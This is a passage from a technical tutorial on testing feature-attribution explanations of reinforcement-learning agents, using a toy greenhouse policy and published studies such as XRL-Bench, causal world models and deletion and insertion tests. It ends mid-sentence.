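The test is too easy without correlated variables. For example, conditional and marginal Shapley values are identical when the features are independent, so a test on independent features can't show which of the two a program computes. In the greenhouse, the second light sensor is the irrelevant variable.

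If the known answer is a list of links, such as "temperature affects the action", the simplest score is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no decisions that the method gets right. Accuracy is misleading when real links are rare. If 5 of 100 possible links are real, a method that marks no links is still 95% accurate. Precision and recall reveal such failures. Precision is the share of marked links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the method marks, which is zero in this example.

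If the known answer is a set of weights, the tester can compare their order or their size. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order. For n features without ties it is

1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a feature's rank in the explanation and its rank in the truth. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Kendall's rank correlation instead compares the number of feature pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order. For size, a common choice is the Euclidean distance, √Σ(weight − true weight)², or the mean squared error.

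### Scoring the greenhouse weights

The table shows how well the greenhouse weights, including the causal Shapley weights of (4, 1, 0), match two known answers: the direct effects (3, 1, 0) and the total effects (5, 1, 0). A feature counts as linked to the action if its weight is not zero.

| Weights | Links right | Rank correlation | Distance from direct truth | Distance from total truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
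| Sensitivity (3, 1, 0) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total effect (5, 1, 0) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley (4, 1, 0) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal Shapley (3, 2, 0) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Conditional Shapley (1.92, 1.17, 1.92) | 2 of 3 | 0 | 2.21 | 3.63 |

The link scores and rank correlations are the same whether the true weights are direct or total effects, because both sets contain the same two links in the same order. Only the distances differ, so a paper that measured distance from the direct effects would report sensitivity as perfect and total effects as the worse method, and one that measured distance from the total effects would report the opposite.

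For other policies, even which links count as real depends on whether the known answer is based on direct or total effects. Wang and colleagues studied a simulated car that brakes according to its remaining distance, and its position determines that distance. Marking position as a cause of braking is therefore a false positive if only direct effects count, but correct if total effects count.

A mismatch in units can also distort the score. Marginal Shapley values split the action of 5 among the inputs, whereas the direct truth is a rate of change per unit. Converted to the same units, the direct truth is (3·1, 1·2, 0·1) = (3, 2, 0), and the marginal weights match it exactly. The conditional weights score badly in every column because they measure how much each input helps predict the action, which neither truth measures.

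### Links that depend on the action

Much of the published work of this kind tests causal links in the environment. In a game, which links exist often depends on what the agent does. For example, suppose a vacuum cleaner works on two squares. Its position affects whether the first square will be clean only if it sucks up dirt on this step, because moving left or right leaves the square as it was.

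*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model with a separate equation for each combination of a variable and an action that influences it. In its model of the strategy game StarCraft II, the number of supply depots and barracks affects the size of the army only when the agent trains new units. To explain an action, the method traces the links from the variable that the action changes to the variables that bring reward. One such explanation is that the agent builds supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings later.

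Madumal and colleagues drew the links by hand and fitted the equations to data from the agent's training. They checked the result by using the equations to predict the agent's next action and by testing the explanations on 120 people. Neither check compares the links with a known graph, so a wrong link could go unnoticed if the predictions were still good enough.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn causal links from data and test them against a known graph. Their method first finds the links that exist under any action, then determines which of those links matter under each action.

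The first stage uses conditional independence tests. Let u_i be one of the current state features or action variables, and let v_j be a feature of the next state or some other result of the step. The method draws a link from u_i to v_j if the two remain statistically dependent given all the other current variables.

The condition is necessary because the policy itself creates correlations. The greenhouse agent cools hardest when the sun is strong, so strong cooling coincides with warm air, and someone looking only at the correlation might conclude that cooling heats the greenhouse. Comparing moments with the same sunlight and temperature removes this effect. But if the policy always cools by the same amount in the same state, those moments contain no differences in cooling to compare. Yu and colleagues therefore added noise to the policy of an already trained agent while collecting data to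 explain it.

The tests provably find the right links under two assumptions. The features of the next state must be independent of one another given the current state and action, and no real dependence may be hidden by coincidence. The second assumption, called faithfulness, fails for the greenhouse's two light sensors, s1 and s3, because neither adds information once the other is known. The tests would delete both links and conclude that light has no effect on temperature.

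In the second stage, Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict each v_j from its causes. The network uses attention, a mechanism that gives each input a share of a fixed total. It turns the action into a vector q and learns a vector k_i for each state feature. The share of feature i, which Yu and colleagues call its influence weight, is

α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ exp(k_m · q)),

where the sum runs over all state features linked to v_j. The action itself gets the remaining share, 1 / (1 + Σ exp(k_m · q)). This is a version of the softmax formula, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If two features have scores k · q of 2 and 0, the denominator is 1 + 7.39 + 1 = 9.39, and the shares are 0.79 for the first feature, 0.11 for the second and 0.11 for the action.

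The method then turns the shares into links by keeping, under a given action, only the features whose influence weight exceeds a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 would keep one feature, and 0.1 would keep both.

These weights are a poor measure of effect size. They depend only on the action, so a feature has the same weight in every state where the agent takes that action. The network also multiplies each weight by a second learned vector that depends on the feature's value, so a feature with a small weight can change the prediction more than one with a large weight if its vector is large enough.

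### The planted correlations

To test the method, Yu and colleagues built an environment with four actions and five state features. The features x1 to x4 have random noise added at each step, and the fifth, written c here, works like a clock:

- x1 rises by about 1 per step, whatever the agent does.
- The next x2 equals x1 under action 0, and the current x2 otherwise.
- x3 grows by x1 under action 0, by x2 under action 1, by 5 under action 2 and by 10 under action 3.
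- The next x4 is 0.1·x3 + 0.9·x4.
- c grows by 10, 20, 5 or 5, depending on the action.

Since x1 and c both keep rising, they are strongly correlated, but neither affects the other. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of recovering the links for each action:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Causal discovery for all actions together, then attention | 99.3% |
| Separate causal discovery for each action | 97.0% |
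| Attention alone, starting from a graph with every possible link | 90.0% |

Separate discovery is sound in theory, but it splits the data into four parts, which leaves fewer examples for each test. Attention alone uses all the data but has no step that removes spurious links.

The 90.0% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Counting each pair of a current and a next feature under each action gives 5 · 5 · 4 = 100 possible links, of which the equations above contain 26. On that count, a method that marked no links would score 74%, and an accuracy of 90% would mean ten errors. Accuracy doesn't show whether those errors are invented links or missed ones, which are very different failures for someone reading an explanation. Ten invented links would give a precision of 26/36, or 72%, with perfect recall, while ten missed links would give perfect precision with a recall of 16/26, or 62%.

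The result is good evidence that causal discovery helps, at least in one small environment built for the study. However, it validates links in the environment, and the known answer doesn't include the policy. Yu and colleagues prove, under the same assumptions, that the correct links stay the same when the policy changes, so two agents that use entirely different features would have the same graph. The resulting explanation can show how an action leads to reward, but not which features led the agent to choose it.

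In their second StarCraft example, the agent must produce as many marines (foot soldiers) as it can in 15 minutes. The model has six variables: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. With attention alone, time got an influence weight of about 0.78 for the number of supply depots when the agent builds them. Yu and colleagues rightly call this link spurious, since the passage of time does not itself produce depots. They trace it to the agent's habit of building more depots as the game goes on. But an agent with that habit may well use the time to decide when to build, in which case the link would be roughly right about how the agent decides, even though it is wrong about how the game works.

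The full method removed that link, but it also missed a real one. In StarCraft, workers gather the minerals that pay for everything else, yet the learned graph has no link from workers to money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not explored building workers enough for the data to contain sufficient evidence of the effect.

A missing link can therefore mean that a variable has no influence or that the agent never tried it. In a Moon-landing task, the tests found no causes at all for whether the craft had come to rest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a policy that produced too little evidence for the tests, but they add that resting is "not an important consideration" for the agent. The second conclusion does not follow, because an agent could value coming to rest highly and still produce too few examples for a statistical test.

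### A twin policy

To find out which features a policy uses, a tester might add an irrelevant feature to the environment, train an agent and expect that feature to have a weight of zero. That expectation is wrong if the network has learned to use the feature.

Take a twin of the greenhouse policy:

a = 1.5·s1 + 1·s2 + 1.5·s3.

The twin matches the original in every state that occurs, as did the earlier policy that relied entirely on the second sensor. The twin takes half of its light reading from that sensor, so its direct effects are (1.5, 1, 1.5).

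If training produces the twin and the tester scores explanations against the planted answer of (3, 1, 0), a correct sensitivity calculation gets two of the three links right, at a distance of 2.12 from that answer. A faulty program that printed (3, 1, 0) for every network would get a perfect score.

Training can easily produce such a twin. Many training methods penalise the sum of the squared parameters to keep them small. For the two light readings, that sum is 3² + 0² = 9 in the original policy and 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 in the twin, so the penalty favours the twin.

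Covering the second sensor would reveal the twin, since for (1, 2, 0) it returns 3.5 instead of 5. For a small policy, though, this sensitivity check is circular because it repeats the method's own calculation. Known-answer tests are more useful for methods that compute their weights indirectly, through a fitted graph or an approximation.

One way to avoid the problem is to write the policy by hand, as in the greenhouse. Another is to withhold the planted features from the network. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* includes an agent built this way, although its purpose there was to demonstrate robustness. The researchers added eight features to CartPole, a pole-balancing task. These features indicated the best action during training but were pure noise in the test. An agent given all 12 features scored 416 in training conditions and 15 in the test, while an agent given only the four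 original features scored 500 in both.

For the second agent, the correct direct effect of every planted feature is zero, regardless of how training went. This agent is a useful test of methods that work from logs, because the planted features predict its actions well and a careless method would assign them nonzero effects. Methods that use the network's gradients pass automatically, because the network doesn't take these features as inputs. For the first agent, the collapse shows that the planted features mattered, but not how much weight each should get.

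Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, offer another possible starting point. They generate the best policy first, as a network with fixed weights, and then reward the agent for matching it. The reward for each step is max(0, 4·(similarity − 0.75)), where similarity is 1 minus the mean absolute difference between the agent's action and the best one. Because the best policy is known, anyone could compute its exact gradients or Shapley values. The agent also observes the step count and the reward it has accumulated since reward was last delivered. Neither affects the best action, so both could serve as irrelevant features.

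Pleiss and colleagues use these environments to score agents, but a trained agent may not have the same weights as the best policy. The environments make it less likely that policies with different weights will show the same behaviour. Starting states are spread evenly over all combinations of feature values, so two policies that differ on a sizeable share of those combinations will differ in observable behaviour. But the even spread also leaves the main state features uncorrelated, which removes the difficulty that the test is supposed to include. Adding a copy of one feature would restore that difficulty, but it would also bring back policies that behave the same despite having different weights.

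### Random scores as a yardstick

Some demonstrations compare an explanation with random numbers instead of a known answer. The same survey reports that its causal explanations, which scored features by the gradient of a learned model of the environment, have "82% lower variance" than random ones. The researchers measured how much the scores varied across a group of similar states.

| Task | Variance of causal scores | Variance of random scores | Reduction |
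|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.003 | 0.076 | 96% |
| Lunar Lander | 0.023 | 0.074 | 68% |

The 82% is the average of the two reductions in variance. It measures consistency, and a wrong explanation can be perfectly consistent. A program that always named the second greenhouse sensor as the cause would have zero variance, which is a 100% reduction.

The baseline is also unclear. The survey calls it random but describes it as assigning "uniform importance to all features". Equal importance in every state would have zero variance and would have won the comparison. The reported values are close to 0.083, the variance of numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the researchers probably used new random numbers for each state. Almost any fixed calculation would have lower variance. CartPole's equations of motion are also nearly linear while the pole is close to upright, so an accurate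 model's gradients should hardly vary between those states.

The survey reports two further checks. The first is that the learned model's predictions of the next state correlate with the true next state at 0.9997 in CartPole and 0.994 in Lunar Lander. This compares the model with a known answer, but it tests predictions, while the explanation consists of gradients. A model that always predicted no change could also correlate highly in tasks where the state changes little in one step. The second check is the agreement with physics discussed earlier. Since CartPole runs on a few published equations, the researchers could have computed the exact gradients and measured the error in their own, though this would still test the model of the cart and pole rather than explain the agent.

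Even when the answer is known, a test can mislead if its baseline is too weak. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) planted a behaviour in a language model during reinforcement learning and tested whether attribution methods could identify the training attempts that taught it. The methods attributed behaviour to training data rather than to state features, but the same problem applies to both. A control that ranked training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three training runs, it matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour. Beating chance was therefore little evidence that a method had traced the behaviour to its source. For greenhouse weights, an equally simple control would rank features by how much they vary.

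### Exact Shapley values as the answer

If a task is small enough, exact Shapley values can serve as the known answer. Beechey and Şimşek used them this way in the smaller version of their code-breaking game. To explain outcomes, they first approximate how the agent acts when it knows only some features, then the return it would collect, and then the Shapley values. They trained the later stages twice, once on exact results from the stage before and once on approximate ones. The versions trained on approximations were less accurate, so part of the final error came from earlier stages.

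A low error is less meaningful when the correct weights are near zero. Beechey and Şimşek also trained explanation networks alongside an agent that was still learning. At the start, the agent's value estimates hardly depended on the features, so the correct weights were close to zero. Untrained explanation networks also output values close to zero, so the error was low before they had learned anything. The error then jumped as the agent improved, unless the researchers updated the explanation networks at least ten times per policy update (they tried 1, 2, 10 and 50). Reporting the error of an all-zero explanation alongside the method's error would reveal such cases.

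The 36-feature version is too large for exact values to be computed. The training loss of the network that outputs the weights fell to about 0.002, but Beechey and Şimşek warn that this does not measure accuracy. A low loss shows that the network agrees with the approximations it learned from, which may themselves be wrong. As a partial check, Beechey and Şimşek show that in a sample position the rows for guesses not yet made had almost no weight, as one would hope for features that the best policy doesn't need. This is encouraging but not exact, because under the conditional method an empty row can still carry information by showing how far the game has got.

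An exact Shapley calculation also depends on the choice of characteristic function. Conditional weights are the same for the original greenhouse policy and its twin, so even exact values would not show which light sensor the policy reads.

### Agents whose calculation is known

Some agents do not need a network. If a task is small and fully specified, a planner can calculate the best policy directly. The specification is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions, the probability T of each next state and the reward R. The planner computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

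V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′)·[R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)],

where γ is the discount on later rewards. It then picks the action with the highest expected value.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) turns this calculation into a structural causal model. Each reward, probability and state value becomes a variable, and the planner's equations connect them. Unlike a trained network, these agents have a mechanism that is written down, so the internal standard is easy to apply to them. A second, simpler model connects state features to actions under a fixed policy.

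They define a cause with the help of contingencies, changes to other variables that bring out a hidden influence. Recall the car that brakes when either of two obstacle sensors fires. When both fire, switching off the first matters only if the second is off too, so the first sensor is a cause with a contingency of one variable. Its responsibility is

1 / (1 + number of variables in the contingency),

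which is ½ here and would be 1 if it were the only sensor firing. The method, Mean RESP, averages such scores over many possible contingencies and alternative values.

Nashed and colleagues describe a robot that crosses a grid with four goals and can stop for repairs. At one junction it turns left. When a repair subtracts 1 point, two of the goal rewards are causes of the turn, with responsibilities of 0.55 and 0.30. When a repair adds 2 points, only the first is still a cause. The robot now gains points by being repaired over and over, so it will never reach the second goal, and that goal's reward on its own can't change its choice. Nashed and colleagues point out that such an explanation can reveal a badly specified reward. The explanation is also easy to verify, because a reader can recalculate the plan with a different reward.

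The state-feature model gives exact results when the states are discrete. For rewards, probabilities and values, the method is exact when the process unfolds in layers, as in a task with a fixed number of steps, and approximate otherwise.

The number of contingencies grows exponentially with the number of features, so exact scores take too long to compute when there are many features. Nashed and colleagues therefore also estimate the scores from random samples. They prove that sampling never labels a variable as a cause if it isn't one by their definition. Sampling can miss a real cause, with a probability of at most (1 − r)^n after n samples, where r is the cause's true responsibility. For a responsibility of 0.1, 20 samples could miss the cause up to about 12% of the time.

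To test how well sampling works in practice, Nashed and colleagues took 60 states from Lunar Lander and compared the top-ranked causes after each of 5,000 samples with the exact ones. The Euclidean distance quickly fell towards zero, while Spearman's rank correlation stayed well below 1 for some time. This happens when several causes have almost the same score. If the true scores are (0.50, 0.49, 0.10) and the estimates are (0.49, 0.50, 0.10), the distance is only 0.014 but the rank correlation is 0.5. Kendall's and Spearman's correlations moved together so closely that reporting both adds little. They conclude that no single measure captures how close an approximate explanation is to the exact one. The order must be right if an explanation names only the top cause, but a swap between nearly equal causes is tolerable if it displays the scores.

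The exact answer still depends on the definition of a cause. Nashed and colleagues implemented two definitions from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and some variables count as causes under only one. They also compared the responsibility scores from both definitions with Shapley values on 60 states in each of four tasks. On average, the lists of top features differed by about 10 to 20%, and the two versions of responsibility sometimes agreed less with each other than with the Shapley values. They note that no score in this comparison is better than another, because agreement between two methods does not make either correct.

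Mean RESP can also be run on a neural network by changing its inputs and observing its actions. But the network does not contain its task's rewards and probabilities in readable form, so Mean RESP can measure only how the action depends on the state features.

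## Removing or disturbing the features marked important

For most trained agents, nobody knows the correct feature weights, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They remove or disturb the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the policy's behavior changes. Cheng and colleagues note that the reverse can also be tested, since disturbing the same number of low-ranked features should make little difference. Some studies run both tests while the agent plays and record its score. Others alter single logged states and record only the policy's output, which takes far less computation.

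### Deletion, insertion and noise

A deletion test on one state has five steps:

1. Rank the features by weight, highest first.
2. Record the policy's output in the original state. For an agent that picks from a list of actions, this is usually the probability or Q-value of the action it picked.
3. Replace the top feature with a reference value, such as zero, and record the output again.
4. Replace the second feature as well, then the third, until none is left.
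5. Plot the output against the share of features replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means that the output fell early, so the explanation put influential features first.

In the state (1, 2, 1), the original greenhouse policy, a = 3·s1 + 1·s2 + 0·s3, gives an action of 5. Every feature has an average of zero, so zero is a natural reference value. The sensitivity weights (3, 1, 0) rank the features s1, s2, s3, and replacing them with zero in that order changes the action from 5 to 2, then 0, then 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of (3.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.5. This is the lowest, and therefore best, area of the six possible orders. Their average is 2.5, which is the expected area for a random ranking.

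Ties also need a rule. The conditional Shapley weights (1.92, 1.17, 1.92) are equal for the two light sensors, s1 and s3. The area is 2.17 if s1 comes first and 3.17, which is worse than random, if s3 does.

An insertion test instead starts with every feature at its reference value and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a large area is good. In the greenhouse, the action climbs from 0 to 3, 5 and 5, for an area of 3.5. The deletion and insertion areas always add up to 5 here because the policy is linear, so the insertion test gives no new information. The two tests do give different information for the car that brakes when either of two obstacle sensors fires, because restoring one sensor is enough to make it brake but deleting one changes nothing.

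Noise tests change the feature values only slightly. The tester adds a small random number to each of the K highest-ranked features, repeats this many times and averages the absolute change in output. With K = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the greenhouse action moves by 0.24 on average if the top-ranked feature is sunlight, by 0.08 if it is temperature and not at all if it is the second sensor.

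Zeroing and noise can disagree about which feature matters most. At a hotter moment, (1, 4, 1), the action is 7. Zeroing temperature lowers the action by 4 and zeroing sunlight lowers it by only 3, so the zeroing test ranks temperature first. The noise test still ranks sunlight first because its coefficient is three times as large. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for linear models. The best deletion scores go to methods that multiply each coefficient by the feature's value when the test replaces features with zero, and to methods that report the coefficient alone when it adds noise. In the greenhouse, zeroing therefore favors marginal Shapley values and noise favors sensitivity, but neither result shows that the other method is wrong.

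### The measures in XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, assembled both kinds of test into a benchmark for reinforcement learning. Its five measures are:

- **Masked-important accuracy** (AIM in the benchmark): the share of decisions that stay the same when the K highest-ranked features are set to zero. Lower is better.
- **Masked-unimportant accuracy** (AUM): the same share when the K lowest-ranked features are set to zero. Higher is better.
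- **Prediction gap on important features** (PGI): E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], where f is the model's output and x′ is the state x with a little Gaussian noise on the K highest-ranked features. Higher is better.
- **Prediction gap on unimportant features** (PGU): the same, with noise on the K lowest-ranked features. Lower is better.
- **Relative input stability** (RIS): how much the explanation changes when the state changes slightly. Lower is better.

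For the first four, Xiong and colleagues compute the area under the curve over all values of K, or over every tenth value for images. The formula for stability is

RIS = max over x′ near x of ‖(e_x − e_x′) / e_x‖ / max( ‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε ),

where e_x is the explanation in state x, the divisions run feature by feature, and ε is a small constant that stops the denominator from reaching zero.

A low score, like low variance, doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, because an explanation that never changes scores a perfect 0. A correct explanation can also score badly. Wang and colleagues' simulated car switches from full acceleration to full braking at one point on the road, so an accurate explanation of its behaviour has to change abruptly there. The formula can fail in practice too, because it divides by the original weights, and a feature with a weight of exactly zero, like the second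 greenhouse sensor, gives 0/0.

The benchmark compares seven methods on four environments whose states are tabular (lists of numbers): Cart Pole (4 features), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty (520). It also compares five of the methods on agents that play Breakout and Pong from screen images.

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate Shapley values for neural networks. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a baseline state to the actual state. Perturbation saliency and SARFA disturb the input and measure how the outputs change, and SARFA is meant to discount changes that also affect other actions. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the agent's behavior near the state. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduce, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for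 the trees.

These are the results for Cart Pole:

| Method | Masked-important accuracy (rank) | Prediction gap, important features (rank) | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 (1) | 0.452 (6) | 30.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 (2) | 0.654 (2) | 13.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 (3) | 0.655 (1) | 18.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 (4) | 0.651 (3) | 21.1 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 (5) | 0.411 (7) | 54.7 |
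| SARFA | 0.602 (6) | 0.503 (5) | 54.2 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 (7) | 0.646 (4) | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP ranks first by a clear margin on masked-important accuracy and sixth of seven on the prediction gap. The squared rank differences sum to 44, so Spearman's correlation between the two measures is 1 − 6·44/(7·48) = 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.21 for Flappy Bird, 0.38 for Lunar Lander and exactly 0 for Dunk City Dynasty. With only seven methods, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

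The zeroing measures rank the methods differently from the noise measures. Within each type, the rankings on Cart Pole are almost identical (0.96 for the two zeroing measures and 0.90 for the two noise measures).

### Why the rankings part

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise test for TabularSHAP's middling prediction gaps, arguing that perturbation "lacks a solid theoretical framework". But setting a feature to zero also perturbs the input, usually more than adding noise does.

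A likelier reason is that the two families measure different outputs. Masked accuracy counts decisions. The agents' networks for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird output Q-values, so their prediction gap is presumably a change in the chosen action's Q-value. Gaps of 5 or 6 on Lunar Lander are far too large to be differences in probability. If so, the first family tests explanations of behaviour and the second tests explanations of predictions, which can rank the features differently.

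TabularSHAP's trees may contribute to the difference between the masking and noise results. A tree's output changes in steps, so a small change to a feature matters only near one of the tree's thresholds. The trees can therefore reproduce the agent's decisions but poorly predict how its network responds to slight noise. They can also rely on the wrong feature, as a regression on the greenhouse logs can. Masking would expose that error, so the score of 0.134 is decent evidence that the trees and the agent rely on much the same features on Cart Pole.

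When weights can be negative, the K "most important" features can be defined as those with the largest absolute weights or those with the largest signed weights. Xiong and colleagues scored every method under both definitions and kept the better result. This favours methods with signed weights, which get two attempts, over SARFA and perturbation saliency, which produce only positive weights and therefore have the same ranking under both definitions. Because the better result was chosen separately for each measure, a method's accuracy and prediction gap may come from different rankings of the features.

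The published numbers allow one comparison with chance, which the paper doesn't make. Under a random ranking, masking the K "important" features should give the same accuracy on average as masking the K "unimportant" ones, because both are random sets of K features. If accuracy is higher with the important features masked, at least one of the two scores is worse than a random ranking would get on average. This happens in 10 of the 28 combinations of method and tabular environment. Six of the ten are on Flappy Bird, where it happens with every method except TabularSHAP.

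Masked accuracy can also be misleading in Flappy Bird because the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. If masking stopped the agent from ever flapping, it would still match about 91% of its original decisions. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting masked accuracy separately for each action.

Zero is an odd choice of blank for Cart Pole. The four features are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and zero means centred, upright or at rest. Zeroing the pole's angle makes the pole appear vertical to the agent instead of hiding the angle, and a good agent keeps the pole close to vertical most of the time. With only four features, one could at least score all 24 possible rankings and report where each method's ranking falls among them.

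### States the agent never meets

The main objection to all these tests is that they can create impossible states. Zeroing s1 in the greenhouse state (1, 2, 1) gives (0, 2, 1), in which one light sensor reads average and the other reads bright. This cannot happen, since s3 always equals s1. The change in a neural network's output then reflects both the loss of the sunlight reading and the strangeness of the input, but the test counts all of it as an effect of the loss.

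Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, warn that masked inputs may fall in regions with hardly any training data, where the model's output is unreliable. These regions can be large for a competent agent because it keeps its environment in a narrow range of states.

XRL-Bench's Pong results look like a case of this. When the researchers blanked the pixels that the methods marked unimportant, the agent chose the same action as before only 15 to 17% of the time, averaged over K. Picking one of Pong's six actions at random would match 17% of the time. Blanking the important pixels gave 11 to 15%. Black patches seem to disrupt this agent's choices almost regardless of where they are. If so, the gaps between methods are weak evidence about their explanations.

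Picard and colleagues measured the problem in networks that classify photographs. They compared the network's internal representations of altered images and training images, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from any in the training set. Most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar images. Yet insertion seemed more reliable, because its ranking of methods hardly changed when they switched reference values, while deletion's changed a lot. Their explanation is that every insertion curve starts from an image unlike the training images, so the methods that score highest are those that make it resemble them soonest. A ranking of methods can therefore be stable because the test uses unfamiliar images.

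### Realistic replacement values

One response is to replace each removed feature with a value that could have occurred alongside the remaining features. This is the conditional method from the Shapley debate, and it has the same side effect. When s1 is removed from (1, 2, 1), the only realistic replacement is 1, because s3 is still 1, so the action stays at 5. The table gives the deletion area for three rankings, where lower is better. With realistic values, the calculation uses the average action over all replacements consistent with the remaining features.

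| Ranking | Zero as replacement | Realistic replacement |
|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, s3 | 1.5 | 4.17 |
| s1, s3, s2 | 2.17 | 3.67 |
| s3, s1, s2 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

Of the three rankings, the one that describes the policy correctly scores worst on the realistic test. A ranking scores better if both light sensors are removed early, because the information about sunlight disappears only when both are gone.

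Replacing deleted features with generated images has the same problem. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A deletion test removes the snow first, and the image generator fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the scene is snowy. The same would probably happen with an agent trained on Pong, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that a good generator could put a deleted ball back at the right height.

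Realistic values also take more work to obtain for a policy than for a fixed dataset, because the set of realistic states depends on the policy. Beechey and Şimşek discuss reusing the experience stored during training, which comes from a series of earlier policies. One can reweight those states to match how often the final policy visits them, but the estimates become noisier the more the policies differ. States that the final policy visits often but earlier policies rarely reached remain poorly covered, and the estimates must be redone if the agent trains further.

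### Retraining, and repeating the test

Another response to this problem is remove-and-retrain, usually called ROAR. The tester removes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model and compares its performance with the original's. Because the new model was trained without those features, inputs that lack them resemble its training data. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings in the benchmark that introduced this approach.

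Liu and colleagues list two weaknesses of retraining, the amount of computation it takes and its unreliable results when features are strongly correlated. The greenhouse example is the most extreme case of the second. A new agent trained without s1 learns to read s3 instead and cools just as well, so s1 appears to be worthless even though it has the largest coefficient. Retraining tests whether the task can be done without a feature, which can't establish whether the original policy used it.

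A full curve over D features requires D + 1 trained models. For Dunk City Dynasty, that would mean 521 agents for each explanation method, and several times as many to average out variation between training runs. A classifier can be retrained on an edited copy of the same data, but a new agent gathers its own experience and reaches states the old agent never saw. Its training therefore requires explanations of the old policy in states where that policy has no established behavior.

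The easiest response is to run the same test under several perturbations and report all the results. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this with two kinds of perturbation, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Picard and colleagues used 11 replacement rules, including noise, constant values, shuffled patches and image-frequency filters. For an agent, this requires only more queries to the policy on logged states, so the agent doesn't have to play any further. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* names other settings worth varying, such as the size of the region replaced at each step.

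An explanation that scores best under every rule has much stronger support than a single score could give it. If the winner changes with the rule, the result is fragile and the tester still has to choose. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) therefore treats such scores as complementary rather than definitive evidence of what a model relies on.

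Choosing a perturbation is easier when it corresponds to a real fault. For example, an engineer who worries that a greenhouse sensor will fail and report zero should set that sensor's reading to zero.

### When the method has already seen the test

Many explanation methods compute their weights by masking features, so a masking test evaluates those weights with the same operation that produced them. Suppose a program zeroes the greenhouse features one at a time and reports the drops, (3, 2, 0), as their weights. If the policy is linear and the reference value is zero, ranking the features by these weights is guaranteed to give the best possible deletion area, so the test could catch little besides a bug.

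In reinforcement learning, *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, VisionMask, whose training objective closely resembles the insertion and deletion tests used to evaluate it. VisionMask trains a network to draw a saliency map for each action of an agent that sees images. The objective rewards a map if the agent still picks its original action when it sees only the highlighted pixels, with the rest filled with a background value. It also rewards the map if the agent becomes equally likely to pick any action when the highlighted pixels are replaced instead. Zuo and colleagues then compare VisionMask with five other methods on the insertion and deletion tests, and VisionMask scores best.

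The result shows that the training worked, and a map that affects the agent in this way is useful. But the comparison is unfair to methods such as perturbation saliency, which were not optimised for the metric. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does at least state that its method is designed to optimise the area under the insertion and deletion curves.

Smaller overlaps between a method and a measure also matter. XRL-Bench's TabularLIME ranks last on masked-important accuracy in Cart Pole, yet it has the best prediction gaps of both kinds in Lunar Lander and Dunk City Dynasty. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it does well because the method and the measure both perturb the state with respect to the same target action. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) handles this issue well by warning that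 one of its measures may favour methods like its own, because both blank out the same short windows of the signal.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of weighting the columns of a database. Three of them replace a column with its average or most common value, as the fidelity test does. The fourth learns a mask by mixing in values from other rows, so it is the only one tested with a different perturbation from its own. The test still sometimes failed to separate the methods. In one task, two methods had nearly the same fidelity, although the similarity between their column rankings was only 0.68 (where 1 means identical).

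A fairer comparison would use a perturbation that none of the competing methods uses. Such a perturbation can be hard to find because many methods use zeroing, blurring or noise.

### Testing links between agents

The same tests apply when an explanation weights links instead of features. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, study teams of three to five simulated robots that navigate, squeeze through a passage or search for a landmark. The robots exchange messages over a graph G, with one node per robot and one link per channel. An explanation is a subgraph S that should contain the influential links. With F for the policy's output, the scores are:

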